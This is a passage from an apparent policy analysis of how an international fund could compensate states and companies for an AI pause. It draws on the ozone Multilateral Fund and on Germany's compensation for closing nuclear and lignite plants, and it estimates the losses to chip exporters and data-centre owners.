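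The best evidence that the fund drew countries into the Protocol is that China and India stayed out until the fund was agreed. But non-members also faced the Protocol's trade ban, and refrigerators that used CFCs were becoming harder to export as rich countries gave up the chemicals. A country with growing manufacturing therefore had reason to join even without the fund. Members still face penalties, too. In 2025 the parties barred North Korea from trading in HCFCs, the first time they had suspended a member's right to trade in a controlled substance.

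Substitutes also became easier to adopt. Chemical companies had developed replacements for many uses, and some now save users money. *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (Andersen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that lower running and servicing costs make up for the slightly higher price of new cooling equipment, and that a faster switch would be cheaper for the fund's donors too. If so, the fund is partly paying for changes that owners would eventually make for their own benefit. It may still be needed where buyers can't afford the upfront price. In July 2026 the Executive Committee approved its first revolving funds, which lend for efficient equipment and lend again as borrowers repay. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) puts the first two, covering Thailand, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan, at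 about $44 million.

Progress on HFCs is harder to credit to the fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets, and the fund has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries. However, production and use in Article 5 countries began to fall in 2023, a year before any limit applied to them. The Multilateral Fund's *US$295.6 million* (2026) reports spending that amount on the HFC effort over ten years, so some governments may have been preparing with the fund's help. Falling demand for the older refrigerants could also explain the decline. The figures also depend on what countries report, and measurements show more HFC-23, a by-product, in the atmosphere than those reports account for.

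The fund probably did most to bring countries into the treaty and help them meet deadlines they would otherwise have missed. It worked alongside trade restrictions, much as a penalty for staying out reduced the payment needed in the earlier three-state example. The fund also made the restrictions easier to accept, because a poor country facing a trade ban could join without paying for the whole change itself. Nobody has shown that $4.38 billion would have been enough without the ban.

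### From refrigerants to frontier AI

A converted air-conditioner factory still makes air conditioners, so an accountant can measure the incremental cost by comparing two ways of making nearly the same product, with most of the difference shown on invoices. Frontier AI has no equivalent substitute. A pause is meant to prevent more capable systems, so a harmless replacement with all the same capabilities would defeat its purpose. Existing models can do part of the work, but the rest of the loss is the value of systems that nobody has built.

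Idle capacity is the item on the Indicative List closest to the costs of an AI pause, but the match is poor because an AI fund would have to pay for partial idleness. A data centre that can't train new models may still run old ones, and a chip factory may work at 60% of capacity. The list's instruction to look for other uses of existing plant would limit claims from data centres, since their owners could claim only the income they still lost after switching to permitted work.

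Some costs of a pause do resemble conversion costs. Moving chips into monitored sites, as the MIRI draft requires, would take inspectors, secure buildings, customs checks and a register of chips. All of these have prices, so a fund could cover them with rules close to the ozone fund's, perhaps with a maximum payment per chip in place of the threshold per kilogram. It should also pay small states a fixed minimum, because their monitoring costs would not shrink in proportion to the number of chips they have. Cuba and the island states described the same difficulty.

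Compensating countries for business lost to an AI pause would take far more money. An average ozone project costs less than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring. The hypothetical exporter in the first section lost $15 billion in a year, more than three times everything the ozone fund has approved since 1991. Ozone costs should also fall as countries finish converting, and the Panel estimates them at between $600 million and $700 million for 2033–2035. The income a country forgoes under an AI pause could grow every year if AI would otherwise have kept improving.

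The ozone fund moves money from rich countries to poorer ones, which donors can defend as aid. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, however, are rich. On the UN scale, the Netherlands would be a contributor, while Taiwan, which is not a UN member, would have no assessed share. An AI fund that copied Article 5 would therefore leave out the states whose cooperation it most needed to buy.

Negotiators could name the fund's recipients in an AI pause treaty instead of using an income test. The Montreal Protocol already allows some wealthy states, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, into its developing-country group because the legal test depends on past chemical use. But donor legislatures might find payments to a rich chipmaking economy much harder to accept than grants for refrigerator factories in Ghana.

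In a fund for an AI pause, the foreign-ownership deduction would rule out compensating American cloud companies for data centres they own abroad, which donors might welcome. But it would also cut payments for chip factories with large foreign shareholdings, even though the host country would still lose the jobs, tax revenue and orders. A fund meant to keep governments in the agreement would do better to separate national losses from shareholders' losses and decide which it covers.

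The equal division of committee seats between contributors and recipients is worth copying, because neither group could then rewrite the rules alone. But it depends on the two groups being distinct. The United States would probably be one of the largest contributors to an AI fund, and it is home to Nvidia and many of the data centres a pause would leave underused. It would benefit from generous rules when its own companies could claim and from strict ones when the claimants were foreign.

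## Estimating what a pause would cost each group of states

Company accounts from 2026 give a rough idea of what a pause would cost chip exporters and data-centre investors. They are little help in estimating the cost to developing countries, whose main loss would be future growth.

### From a loss to a claim

After choosing a baseline, assessors would separate one-off losses from yearly ones. A one-off loss is a fall in the value of something already built, which its owner records as a write-down. A yearly loss is future income, such as export earnings, that the pause prevents.

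Compensating an owner for both lost income and lost asset value can pay for the same loss twice, because the value of a data centre is mostly the income that buyers expect from it. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion to build and its owner expected it to earn $3 billion a year, after running costs, for another five years. Under a pause it can only run existing models and earns $2.2 billion a year, so the owner loses $0.8 billion a year. At a discount rate of 8%, five years of that loss are worth about $3.2 billion today, which is also roughly how much the data centre's price would fall. A fund could pay $0.8 billion each year or $3.2 billion at the start, but not both. If it did not deduct what the data centre still earns, the claim would come to about $12 billion, more than the data centre cost to build.

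The same money also passes through several companies' accounts. An AI developer pays a cloud company, which pays Nvidia for chips, and Nvidia pays TSMC, which pays ASML. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of a data centre's cost. Adding the full value of data centres to the full sales of the firms that equipped them would therefore count most of the data centres' value at least twice.

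Loans further complicate the estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the infrastructure of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. About $35 billion was for Google's TPU chips, and the chip company Broadcom conditionally backs much of that sum in case Anthropic stops paying. If it did, the lenders and Broadcom could both report a loss on the same chips.

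A fund could avoid counting the same loss twice by dividing claims by delivery date. Only the data centre's owner would claim for chips already delivered. Chips that are no longer ordered would be claimed for only by the exporters, because an investor who cancels a planned data centre keeps the money it would have cost. TSMC would have to deduct from its claim the price of any machines it no longer needs, since ASML would be claiming for that sale.

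### What Anthropic has already promised to spend

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to its stock-market filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). About $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*). About $447.5 billion is payable by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Agreements worth $213.8 billion depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or include a right to terminate, which leaves about $682 billion in firmer commitments.

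A pause would not turn all of this into a loss, since Anthropic would still need a great deal of compute to serve its customers. The contracts are a better guide to who would bear the loss than to its size. Tully counts seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion and finds that 70% of that value is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. The cloud companies would lose little on that portion as long as Anthropic could pay. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end that agreement with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. A pause could therefore leave SpaceX with chips that no customer is paying to use.

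The commitments also depend on revenue growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so it has committed to spend about thirteen times its current annual revenue. If a pause held revenue near that level, Anthropic might be unable to honour even its non-cancellable contracts, and its suppliers and their lenders would bear the loss.

Nearly all of these companies are American. An assessor can learn little from the contracts about what Taiwan or South Korea could claim, except that both are counting on the chip orders that such spending pays for. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also describes how Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply Anthropic, own stakes in it and buy its products, so the effects of a pause could appear in three parts of the same company's accounts.

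### How much compute a training cap would free

The mildest kind of pause would cap training but leave every chip free to run existing models. Its cost depends on how much compute now goes into training and research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users, a split of 60 to 40.

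Smaller developers serve fewer users. In the first half of 2025 the Chinese company Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on serving users. A training cap would therefore idle a larger share of a trailing developer's compute than of a leader's.

Most of the world's AI chips do other work, however. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest frontier developers total the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long new chips take to install, so the five developers had between 38% and 51% of it. If research and training took 50% to 60% of their share, a cap would free about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute.

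OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry, which could raise that figure. The consultancy Futurum (2026), looking at a narrower market, expects training to fall from 41.4% of infrastructure spending on AI platforms to 28.3% by 2030, which would lower it. The figure also depends on the wording of the treaty. Epoch AI found that final training runs take only a small share of what developers spend on research compute, and most of the rest goes on experiments. A cap on large runs alone would leave many of those experiments legal, though developers would have less reason to do them.

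Owners could probably rent most of the freed chips to other customers at first. Compute was scarce in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% by May, and Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term compute. Some customers are paying now because they expect better models later, so demand might not last.

Developers might make more money in the first year of a pause. Anthropic spent almost as much on training in 2025 as it earned in revenue, and under a pause it could stop most of that spending without falling behind its rivals. Its shareholders would still lose heavily. Tully reported an expected stock-market value of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion, which is 26 to 29 times annualized third-quarter revenue and makes sense only if the company keeps growing fast. A fund that compensated shareholders for falling prices would be paying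 for growth that might not have happened even without a pause.

### Limiting chip production as well

The MIRI draft's cap on chip production, which would allow little more than the replacement of ageing chips, would greatly raise the cost of a pause for chip exporters. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and expects similar growth in 2026. That would bring the stock to about 60 million by the end of 2026, 40 million of them new. If chips last five years, replacing them would take about 12 million a year, or 30% of projected 2026 production.

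Even that may be too optimistic for the early years, because two-thirds of the chips would be less than a year old when the cap began and few would need replacing soon. Production could fall by 90% before recovering.

Machine makers would lose proportionally more than chip makers, because factories buy most of their machines to expand. A factory working at a third of its capacity can go years without needing another machine.

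The same production cap would benefit owners of existing chips. Their hardware normally loses value as faster chips arrive, and the cap would slow that loss. It would also keep compute scarce, so rental prices might rise. Part of what Taiwan and South Korea lost would then become extra income for data-centre owners, most of them American. Ignoring this gain would overstate the cost of the pause to the United States.

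Under Plan A, where compute keeps growing, the main losses would come from relocation. The plan would place new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where each side could destroy its own data centres if the deal collapsed and the other side tried to seize them. Owners who had to move existing chips to sites that both sides can audit would keep the equipment but could lose the buildings and power connections, which are about a fifth of a data centre's cost.

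### Growth forgone

Developing countries export few AI chips, and foreign companies own many of the data centres on their territory. They would claim compensation on the grounds that better AI would have made them richer, and economists disagree widely about how much richer.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by a total of no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He reasoned that AI could profitably take over about 5% of work tasks in that time and would cut their cost by about 14%, and multiplying the two gives 0.7%. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years, because they thought it could do up to a quarter of current work. The two estimates differ mainly over how many tasks AI will do and how soon.

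Both estimates predate the AI agents of 2026, which handle longer and more varied work than the systems those economists had seen, so the lower estimate may be too low. Plan A's planners put growth much higher than either estimate, at 10% a year or more.

These estimates assume that developing countries other than China produce about $30 trillion a year. Acemoglu's figure, rounded up to 0.1% a year to allow for extra investment, is worth $30 billion to them in the first year. People could keep using existing models during a pause, so these countries might lose only half of that, or $15 billion. If they lost all of the gain implied by Goldman's figure, they would forgo $210 billion. At 10% growth they would forgo $3 trillion, which is 200 times the lowest estimate.

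Forgone growth is potentially the largest cost, and it varies the most. Rich countries would forgo growth too. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so at Goldman's rate of about 0.7% a year, the world would give up more than $700 billion in the first year.

Poorer countries might lose almost nothing in the first year of a pause, even if their long-run loss were enormous, because many of their businesses have yet to adopt the models that already exist. A fund would struggle to compensate for this loss at all, since nobody could audit it.

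### An estimate by group

TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, 68% of it from high-performance computing, according to *台积电第三季度净利润创新高* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界. At that rate, high-performance computing brings in about $127 billion a year. This figure overstates AI sales because the category also includes processors for personal computers and games consoles, according to TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history*. A range of $100 to $120 billion a year for AI chips seems reasonable, though it excludes the servers that other Taiwanese companies assemble.

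The estimates for other exporters are rougher. Epoch AI puts global capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, and the 80% spent on equipment would be about $800 billion. If memory accounts for 10 to 25% of equipment spending and Korean companies supply four-fifths of the memory, South Korea sells $64 to $160 billion of it a year. TSMC alone plans to invest $60 to $64 billion in 2026. If chip and memory makers together invest $100 to $150 billion a year in capacity for AI, and 40% of that goes to Dutch and Japanese machine makers, those companies receive $40 to $60 billion a year.

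For data centres, the estimate uses the value of what has already been built. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If all AI spending grew at that pace, it was about $590 billion in 2025 and $350 billion in 2024. Writing off each year's spending evenly over five years leaves roughly $1.5 trillion at the end of 2026. The estimate assigns $1 trillion of that to American owners and $100 billion to Gulf investors, though both shares are guesses.

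Exporters would also save the cost of making the chips they didn't sell, so they would lose less than the full value of those sales. TSMC's operating profit was 58.7% of its third-quarter revenue, but its loss could be higher than 58.7 cents per dollar of lost sales because it would still bear the cost of factories already built. Memory and machine makers may have lower margins. The range below assumes that all of these companies would lose 50 to 70 cents per dollar of lost sales, and that workers who lose their jobs would find others.

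| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's AI chip sales, per year | $100bn | $120bn |
| South Korea's AI memory sales, per year | $64bn | $160bn |
| Dutch and Japanese machine sales for AI chips, per year | $40bn | $60bn |
| Income lost per dollar of lost sales | $0.50 | $0.70 |
| Fall in chip and memory sales: training cap only | 20% | 50% |
| Fall in chip and memory sales: production cap too | 70% | 90% |
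| Fall in machine sales: training cap only | 50% | 100% |
| Fall in machine sales: production cap too | 90% | 100% |
| Fall in data-centre values: training cap only | 5% | 30% |
| Fall in data-centre values: production cap too | 0% | 30% |
| Fall in data-centre values: Plan A | 0% | 10% |
| Output forgone by developing countries in the first year | 0.05% | 0.7% |

With only a training cap, chip sales fall by 20% in the low case, matching the smallest share of compute the cap would free. They fall by half in the high case because buyers also give up plans that depended on better models. Data centres lose 5% of their value if owners can recover three-quarters of the income from freed chips, and 30% if they recover none. Under a production cap, the low case assumes that scarcity makes up for the idle chips. For Plan A, the high case assumes that owners have to abandon half of their buildings.

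These assumptions produce the following losses, in billions of dollars.

| Group | Training cap only | Production cap too | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Each year* | | | |
| Taiwan | 10–42 | 35–76 | None, or a gain |
| South Korea | 6–56 | 22–101 | None, or a gain |
| Netherlands and Japan | 10–42 | 18–42 | None, or a gain |
| Developing countries | 15–210 | 15–210 | Unclear |
| Total | 41–350 | 90–429 | Unclear |
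| *Once* | | | |
| American data-centre owners | 50–300 | 0–300 | 0–100 |
| Gulf data-centre owners | 5–30 | 0–30 | 0–10 |
| Total | 55–330 | 0–330 | 0–110 |

The yearly figures cover the first year and use 2026 prices and sales. TSMC's unfinished factories aren't counted as a separate one-off loss, because their value comes from the chip sales that Taiwan is already claiming for. The figure for developing countries is probably too low under a production cap, since a shortage of compute would also slow the spread of existing models.

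The table leaves out the United States, whose losses would be very large. After subtracting spending on Taiwan's chips and all memory, at least $480 billion a year of equipment spending remains, and much of it goes to American chip designers such as Nvidia. A production cap would remove most of their AI sales. The United States would probably pay into a fund rather than draw on it, but its government would have to weigh those lost sales before agreeing to anything.

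### Losses that would have come anyway

All these figures assume that AI spending would have stayed at its 2026 level, but it could easily rise or fall. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call, cites forecasts that TSMC's capital spending will rise again in 2027, to $85 billion according to Goldman Sachs and $90 billion according to UBS. Radar Digital's *TSMC has record profit of NT$ 763 billion in the 3rd quarter* (2026) notes that TSMC itself was more cautious and warned of economic pressures in 2027.

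There were also signs of strain. In *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) estimated that Anthropic's monthly revenue barely grew between July and September. Blodget linked this to the collapsing share prices of companies such as CoreWeave, which borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build data centres and rent them out. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own bills are fixed. According to Epoch AI, once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year for them to keep up their present pace.

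The size of a claim depends heavily on what sales would have been without the pause. Suppose a pause with a production cap begins in 2028 and cuts Taiwan's AI chip sales to $33 billion, which is 30% of a 2026 level of $110 billion. If sales would otherwise have grown by 40% a year to $216 billion, the pause has cost Taiwan $183 billion in sales. If a slump in AI investment would have cut sales by a third to $73 billion, the same pause has cost Taiwan only $40 billion.

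An investment slump before the pause would show up in the accounts, but one that would have come later without the pause would not, so exporters could keep claiming for sales they would have lost anyway. A fund could limit this by paying only for orders that customers had signed before the pause. It could also tie the baseline to sales little affected by the pause, such as those of phone and car chips, though these did not follow AI sales closely during the boom.

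### Beside ozone, aid and climate money

Existing international funds are small compared with most of these losses. The Multilateral Fund's donors promised $360 million of new money for 2027–2029, or $120 million a year. The OECD put official development aid at about $212 billion in 2024, before the United States and others made deep cuts. It put climate finance for developing countries at about $116 billion in 2022, including loans and some private investment.

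| Money per year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund, new contributions, 2027–2029 | 0.12 |
| Climate finance for developing countries, 2022 | 116 |
| Official development aid, 2024 | 212 |
| Exporters' losses, training cap only | 26–140 |
| Exporters' losses, production cap too | 75–219 |
| The same, plus developing countries' forgone growth | 90–429 |

Even the low estimate for exporters under a production cap is more than 600 times the ozone fund's new money. The high estimate exceeds all development aid in 2024. Most of the compensation would go to rich economies, so governments could hardly take it out of their aid budgets.

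A training cap without a production cap looks far more affordable. The low estimate of its cost to exporters is $26 billion a year, about an eighth of development aid. This favors the milder design, but only if inspectors can verify how a growing number of chips is being used.

A production cap would also reduce spending on AI equipment. If purchases fell by 70 to 90%, companies and their lenders would save $560 to $720 billion a year, several times what exporters would lose. But the savings would belong to private investors, who had expected to earn a return on that money.

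A fund could meet the participation constraint without covering the exporters' whole loss, because an exporter that stayed out would still lose the customers who had stopped buying. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Once those two had agreed to a pause, Taiwan would lose most of its frontier orders whether it joined or not. The payment it needed would depend on what it could still earn from buyers outside the pause, and on how much the members valued its help in controlling the supply of chips.

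## What Germany paid the owners of coal and nuclear plants it closed

A government that orders profitable plants to close has to decide which of the owners' losses to pay for. An AI pause would raise this question for data centres, and Germany has already answered it twice for power plants. In 2021 it agreed to pay four nuclear operators about €2.4 billion, after its constitutional court found that parliament had gone back on earlier promises. It also agreed to pay the companies RWE and LEAG up to €4.35 billion to stop burning lignite, a very polluting brown coal. The European Commission, which polices EU subsidies, concluded in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) that German law had not obliged the government to pay RWE anything.

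### The nuclear exit

The German government and the power companies agreed in 2001 to wind down nuclear energy (Federal Constitutional Court, 2020). A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce. Companies could transfer unused amounts to newer reactors, and the law set no closing date.

In December 2010 a new government raised the amount of electricity the reactors were allowed to generate, which extended their operation by about twelve years on average. Three months later, reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan. In July 2011 parliament cancelled the extension and, for the first time, set a closing date for each reactor.

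E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained that the law closing their reactors violated their right to property. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the law. The court held that closing the reactors was not expropriation, which would have required compensation, because the state acquired nothing from the companies. A law that only restricts how owners use their property normally requires compensation only if the burden is unreasonable, so the court looked at each loss separately.

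The court protected the amounts of electricity that parliament had allowed each nuclear plant to produce under the 2002 law. Parliament had granted these amounts to make up for ending the owners' unlimited permission to operate, and to give them a reliable basis for the reactors' remaining years. RWE and Vattenfall could not produce all of theirs before the new closing dates, while their competitors could. The court explained in its summary of the ruling, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), that parliament could have avoided this shortfall by staggering the dates differently, without delaying the final exit from nuclear power.

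The companies received no compensation for losing the much larger extension of 2010. The court saw it as a political decision for which they had given up nothing, and it had lasted too briefly for them to adapt to it. However, the court protected money they had invested in their reactors because of the extension, if they spent it between 8 December 2010, when parliament voted, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of a moratorium. The state had encouraged that spending, and the companies did not have to expect a reversal within the same parliamentary term.

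The court accepted Fukushima as a reason to speed up the nuclear phase-out, even though the accident revealed no new danger in German reactors. It reasoned that, with such a risky technology, lawmakers may respond to an event that only makes the public more aware of the risk. A German government that joined an AI pause after an accident abroad could probably use the same argument, without first having to prove that data centres in Germany were dangerous.

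The companies received no money for years after the ruling. The court gave parliament until June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament passed a compensation law that July, but it would take effect only if the European Commission approved it or confirmed that it needed no approval, and the Commission did neither in binding form. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court announced that the compensation law had never taken effect and that parliament still had to act.

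In March 2021 the government settled with E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall for €2.4 billion. LEAG described the terms to the European Commission when arguing for its own payment. The money covered electricity the companies could no longer produce, at roughly €29 to €33 per megawatt-hour, and investments that had lost their value. In return, the companies ended all their legal disputes over the nuclear exit and gave up the right to start new ones. Vattenfall received about €1.4 billion.

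### The coal exit

Germany's 2020 coal law set 2038 as the latest date for closing every coal plant, but it treated hard coal and lignite differently. Owners of hard-coal plants bid in auctions, stating the payment they would accept to close. The law capped bids at €165,000 per megawatt of capacity in 2020 and lowered the cap in steps to €89,000. An owner who waited too long risked getting nothing, because from 2027 the state could close the remaining plants without compensation. Winning bids in the first round averaged only about €66,000 per megawatt.

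An auction would have worked badly for lignite. RWE and LEAG owned 90% of the capacity, so there would have been little competition. Lignite is also too bulky to transport far, so each plant depends on a nearby mine. The government wanted to plan the closure of both together. It therefore negotiated, and agreed to pay €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG. RWE's share comes to about €295,000 per megawatt, far above the cap for hard coal, although it also covers the effects on the mines.

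A fund for an AI pause could use both methods. Data centres have many owners, who could bid against one another to close or convert them. An auction among factories that make advanced AI processors would have only one serious bidder, TSMC.

The federal government also promised the mining regions up to €40 billion by 2038, about nine times what it offered the plant owners, for projects such as transport links and research institutes. This regional aid is a closer model for a fund that compensates states rather than shareholders.

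### How Germany arrived at €4.35 billion

In 2020, Green members of parliament asked the government for the formula behind the two lignite payments. The reply, *Transparenz bei Ermittlung der Entschädigungen* (Bundesregierung, 2020), listed factors the government had considered, including closing dates, capacity and expected lost earnings, but did not give a formula. In return for the payments, the companies also promised not to sue and gave the state the option to close plants with later closing dates up to three years early at no extra cost.

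Greenpeace then obtained the formula through an information request and commissioned the energy think tank Ember to analyse it. Ember's *Germany's flawed assumptions behind €4.4bn lignite compensation* (2021) reports that the formula paid for four to five years of operation, based on electricity and carbon prices from 2017 to 2019. The formula also counted no savings in fixed costs from closing a plant and its mine.

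Ember thought it would be fairer to use three years, prices from 2020 and partial savings on fixed costs. Any one of these changes would have reduced the total to between €2.1 billion and €2.8 billion, and all three together would have reduced it to €343 million.

The government supplied a different calculation for the Commission's review. It used a model of the European electricity market to estimate each plant's profits hour by hour, with and without the coal law. It then discounted future profits by 7.5% a year, because money that arrives later is worth less today. On this basis, RWE would lose €1.53 billion, and its €2.6 billion in compensation, which the government planned to pay in fifteen yearly instalments, was worth €1.34 billion.

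The European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021) shows how much this result depended on assumptions about the distant future. The model assumed that RWE's plants would otherwise have run until they were between 48 and 70 years old. They would have had to run until 2051 for the lost profits to exceed the payment. Without the four units due to close after 2030, RWE's loss fell to €0.64 billion. LEAG's figure was based on mining two more areas, for which it did not have the necessary permits.

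Critics argued that many of the plants would have closed anyway as carbon permits became more expensive and renewable power expanded. The European Environmental Bureau, an alliance of environmental groups, told the Commission that coal plants worldwide had retired at an average age of 46. By that standard, the deal closed only three of RWE's 15 units and seven of LEAG's 11 early. *Assessment of the planned compensation payments for decommissioning German lignite power plants*, by the research institute Öko-Institut, found the fixed sum unjustified for LEAG and justified for RWE only under certain conditions.

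Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made earlier forecasts obsolete. According to the European Commission, the average wholesale price of German electricity rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022. That October, RWE agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for the same €2.6 billion, while two older units stayed open 15 months longer. The government recalculated RWE's losses, this time counting only profits up to the end of 2026. It found that eight units alone would have earned €2.2 billion, more than the payment's present value, which was now €1.7 billion.

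Those who had expected the market to close the plants were wrong about these years. But the government had not foreseen the war either, so the new figures don't show that its original estimate was sound. The €2.6 billion looks much more like a negotiated price than a measured loss. The government had defended the same amount with three different calculations, and estimates of RWE's potential losses ranged from €154 million, by Greenpeace, to €8.7 billion, by RWE.

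The European Commission approved Germany's compensation to RWE in December 2023, even though it thought Germany could have closed the plants without paying. It accepted that the plants were profitable, that RWE would not otherwise have closed them so soon, and that the agreement prevented years of lawsuits. By then RWE had shut six units without receiving any of the money. It could wait because it had a law and a signed contract to rely on in German courts. A state that closed its chip factories because a fund promised to compensate it would have no comparable court to go to.

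The European Commission did not approve LEAG's payment until November 2025, and the terms were less certain. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, the company can recover fixed additional costs, including support for workers, but an approved formula will determine how much it receives for lost profits.

### Which losses deserve payment

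A law had guaranteed the nuclear operators the right to generate a set amount of electricity. The Commission refused to treat the lignite companies in the same way because no law had guaranteed them anything similar. AI companies would rarely have such a guarantee. A minister's speech in favour of AI would hardly count as one, but a ten-year licence to train models might, particularly if the company had given something up to get it.

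German constitutional law also protects money an owner has already spent more strongly than profits it hoped to make. It does not generally protect companies against new rules that hurt their market. The Commission notes that when the law requires payment, the amount need not leave the owner as well off as it would have been without the new rule. The lignite deal was more generous, since the government justified it mainly by lost profits. A fund that followed the constitutional rule would pay nothing for the chip orders that Taiwan and South Korea expected to win, or for the growth that developing countries hoped for.

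Owners are not always entitled to compensation for investment they have not yet recovered. The Commission cites a 2009 case in which the Constitutional Court ruled against the owner of a laying-hen plant affected by stricter welfare rules. The owner had expected to need 15 to 20 years to recover its investment, but the court found that it had no right to be shielded from changes in the law until then. An asset's remaining economic life still matters, because an owner who has recovered its money has a much weaker claim. A study for the environment ministry estimated that the owner of a lignite plant usually needs about 25 years to do so. Fourteen of RWE's 16 units would have been fully written off by the time they closed, most of them after 50 years or more.

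RWE's other two units opened in 2012 and would still have been worth about €570 million on its books in 2030. The Commission thought RWE should have foreseen an early closure, because Germany had adopted its first national climate target in 1995 and the government had considered in 2010 keeping fossil plants only for balancing and backup. The Commission's view seems harsh, since large power plants take years to build and RWE must have committed much of the money before 2010. An AI fund should judge what an owner could foresee when it signed a binding contract, which may be well before a data centre opens.

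The constitutional tests determine what a government owes a company it can compel. They are less useful for Taiwan or the Netherlands, because nobody can order them to join a pause. Germany could have closed RWE's plants by law, but still thought an agreement was worth €2.6 billion. A state that can refuse to join could ask for much more. A fund might therefore use these tests for data centre owners and negotiate payments with exporting states, as Germany did with its lignite companies.

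### Two data centres

Suppose a company buys a data centre in January 2027 for $10 billion, of which $8 billion pays for chips and other equipment and $2 billion for buildings and power connections. Governments announce talks on a pause in January 2028. Another company buys an identical data centre in January 2029, and the pause begins in January 2030. Both companies write off equipment evenly over five years and buildings over twenty. Both can still recover three-quarters of the remaining value by running existing models.

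| At the start of the pause, $ billion | Bought in 2027 | Bought in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment not yet written off | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Buildings and power not yet written off | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Total unrecovered investment | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Recoverable through permitted work | −3.7 | −6.2 |
| Loss | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Payment if foreseeable losses don't count | 1.2 | 0 |

A fund that based payments only on unrecovered investment would pay more to the company that bought in 2029, because its chips are newer. But that company knew about the talks and could have demanded a lower price or waited. If the fund doesn't pay for foreseeable losses, the company gets nothing. Setting a cut-off date on the day the talks began would have the same result, without an argument over what each buyer knew.

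The 2029 buyer would have a stronger claim to compensation if its own government had subsidised the purchase while negotiating the pause. The German court protected reactor investments made in early 2011 for much the same reason. A government that expects to sign a pause agreement should therefore stop encouraging new data centres, or be ready to compensate the owners of those it encouraged.

These claims shrink much faster over time than claims for power plants do. A lignite plant written off over 25 years loses 8% of its purchase price in two years, while AI equipment written off over five years loses 40%. If the pause began in January 2032 instead, the equipment bought in 2027 would have no book value left. The owner would still have $1.5 billion in buildings and power connections, which it could use for permitted work.

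Two years' notice could thus replace most of the compensation for an existing data centre, just as the Commission considered more than seven years' notice enough for RWE's newest units. But developers could use those two years for the training that the pause is meant to prevent. Notice also would not reduce the industry's total exposure if companies kept buying new chips at their present rate.

Germany took almost ten years to settle with its nuclear operators. If an AI fund took half as long, many owners would have scrapped their chips before their claims were settled. When the pause begins, inspectors should therefore record what equipment each data centre has, how old it is and what customer contracts the centre holds.

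### Foreign owners and investment treaties

Vattenfall is owned by the Swedish state, so it could also challenge the nuclear exit under the Energy Charter Treaty, which allows foreign energy investors to take governments to arbitration. In 2012 it brought a claim of about €4.7 billion against Germany. The 2021 settlement ended the case before it was decided.

Many other treaties, most of them between two countries, give similar rights to investors in any industry. They typically promise fair treatment, and compensation if the state expropriates an investment. An investor can bring a claim without its home government's support. Usually each side picks one arbitrator, and a third presides. If the arbitrators find a breach, they can award damages based on the profits the investor would have made, which may be far more than a German court would grant. The investor can then ask courts in most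 countries to enforce the award against the state's commercial property.

A government that had joined a pause would argue that it acted for public safety and treated foreign and domestic owners alike. Under some newer treaties, such measures rarely amount to expropriation. Investors would probably have the strongest claims where an official had given them a specific assurance.

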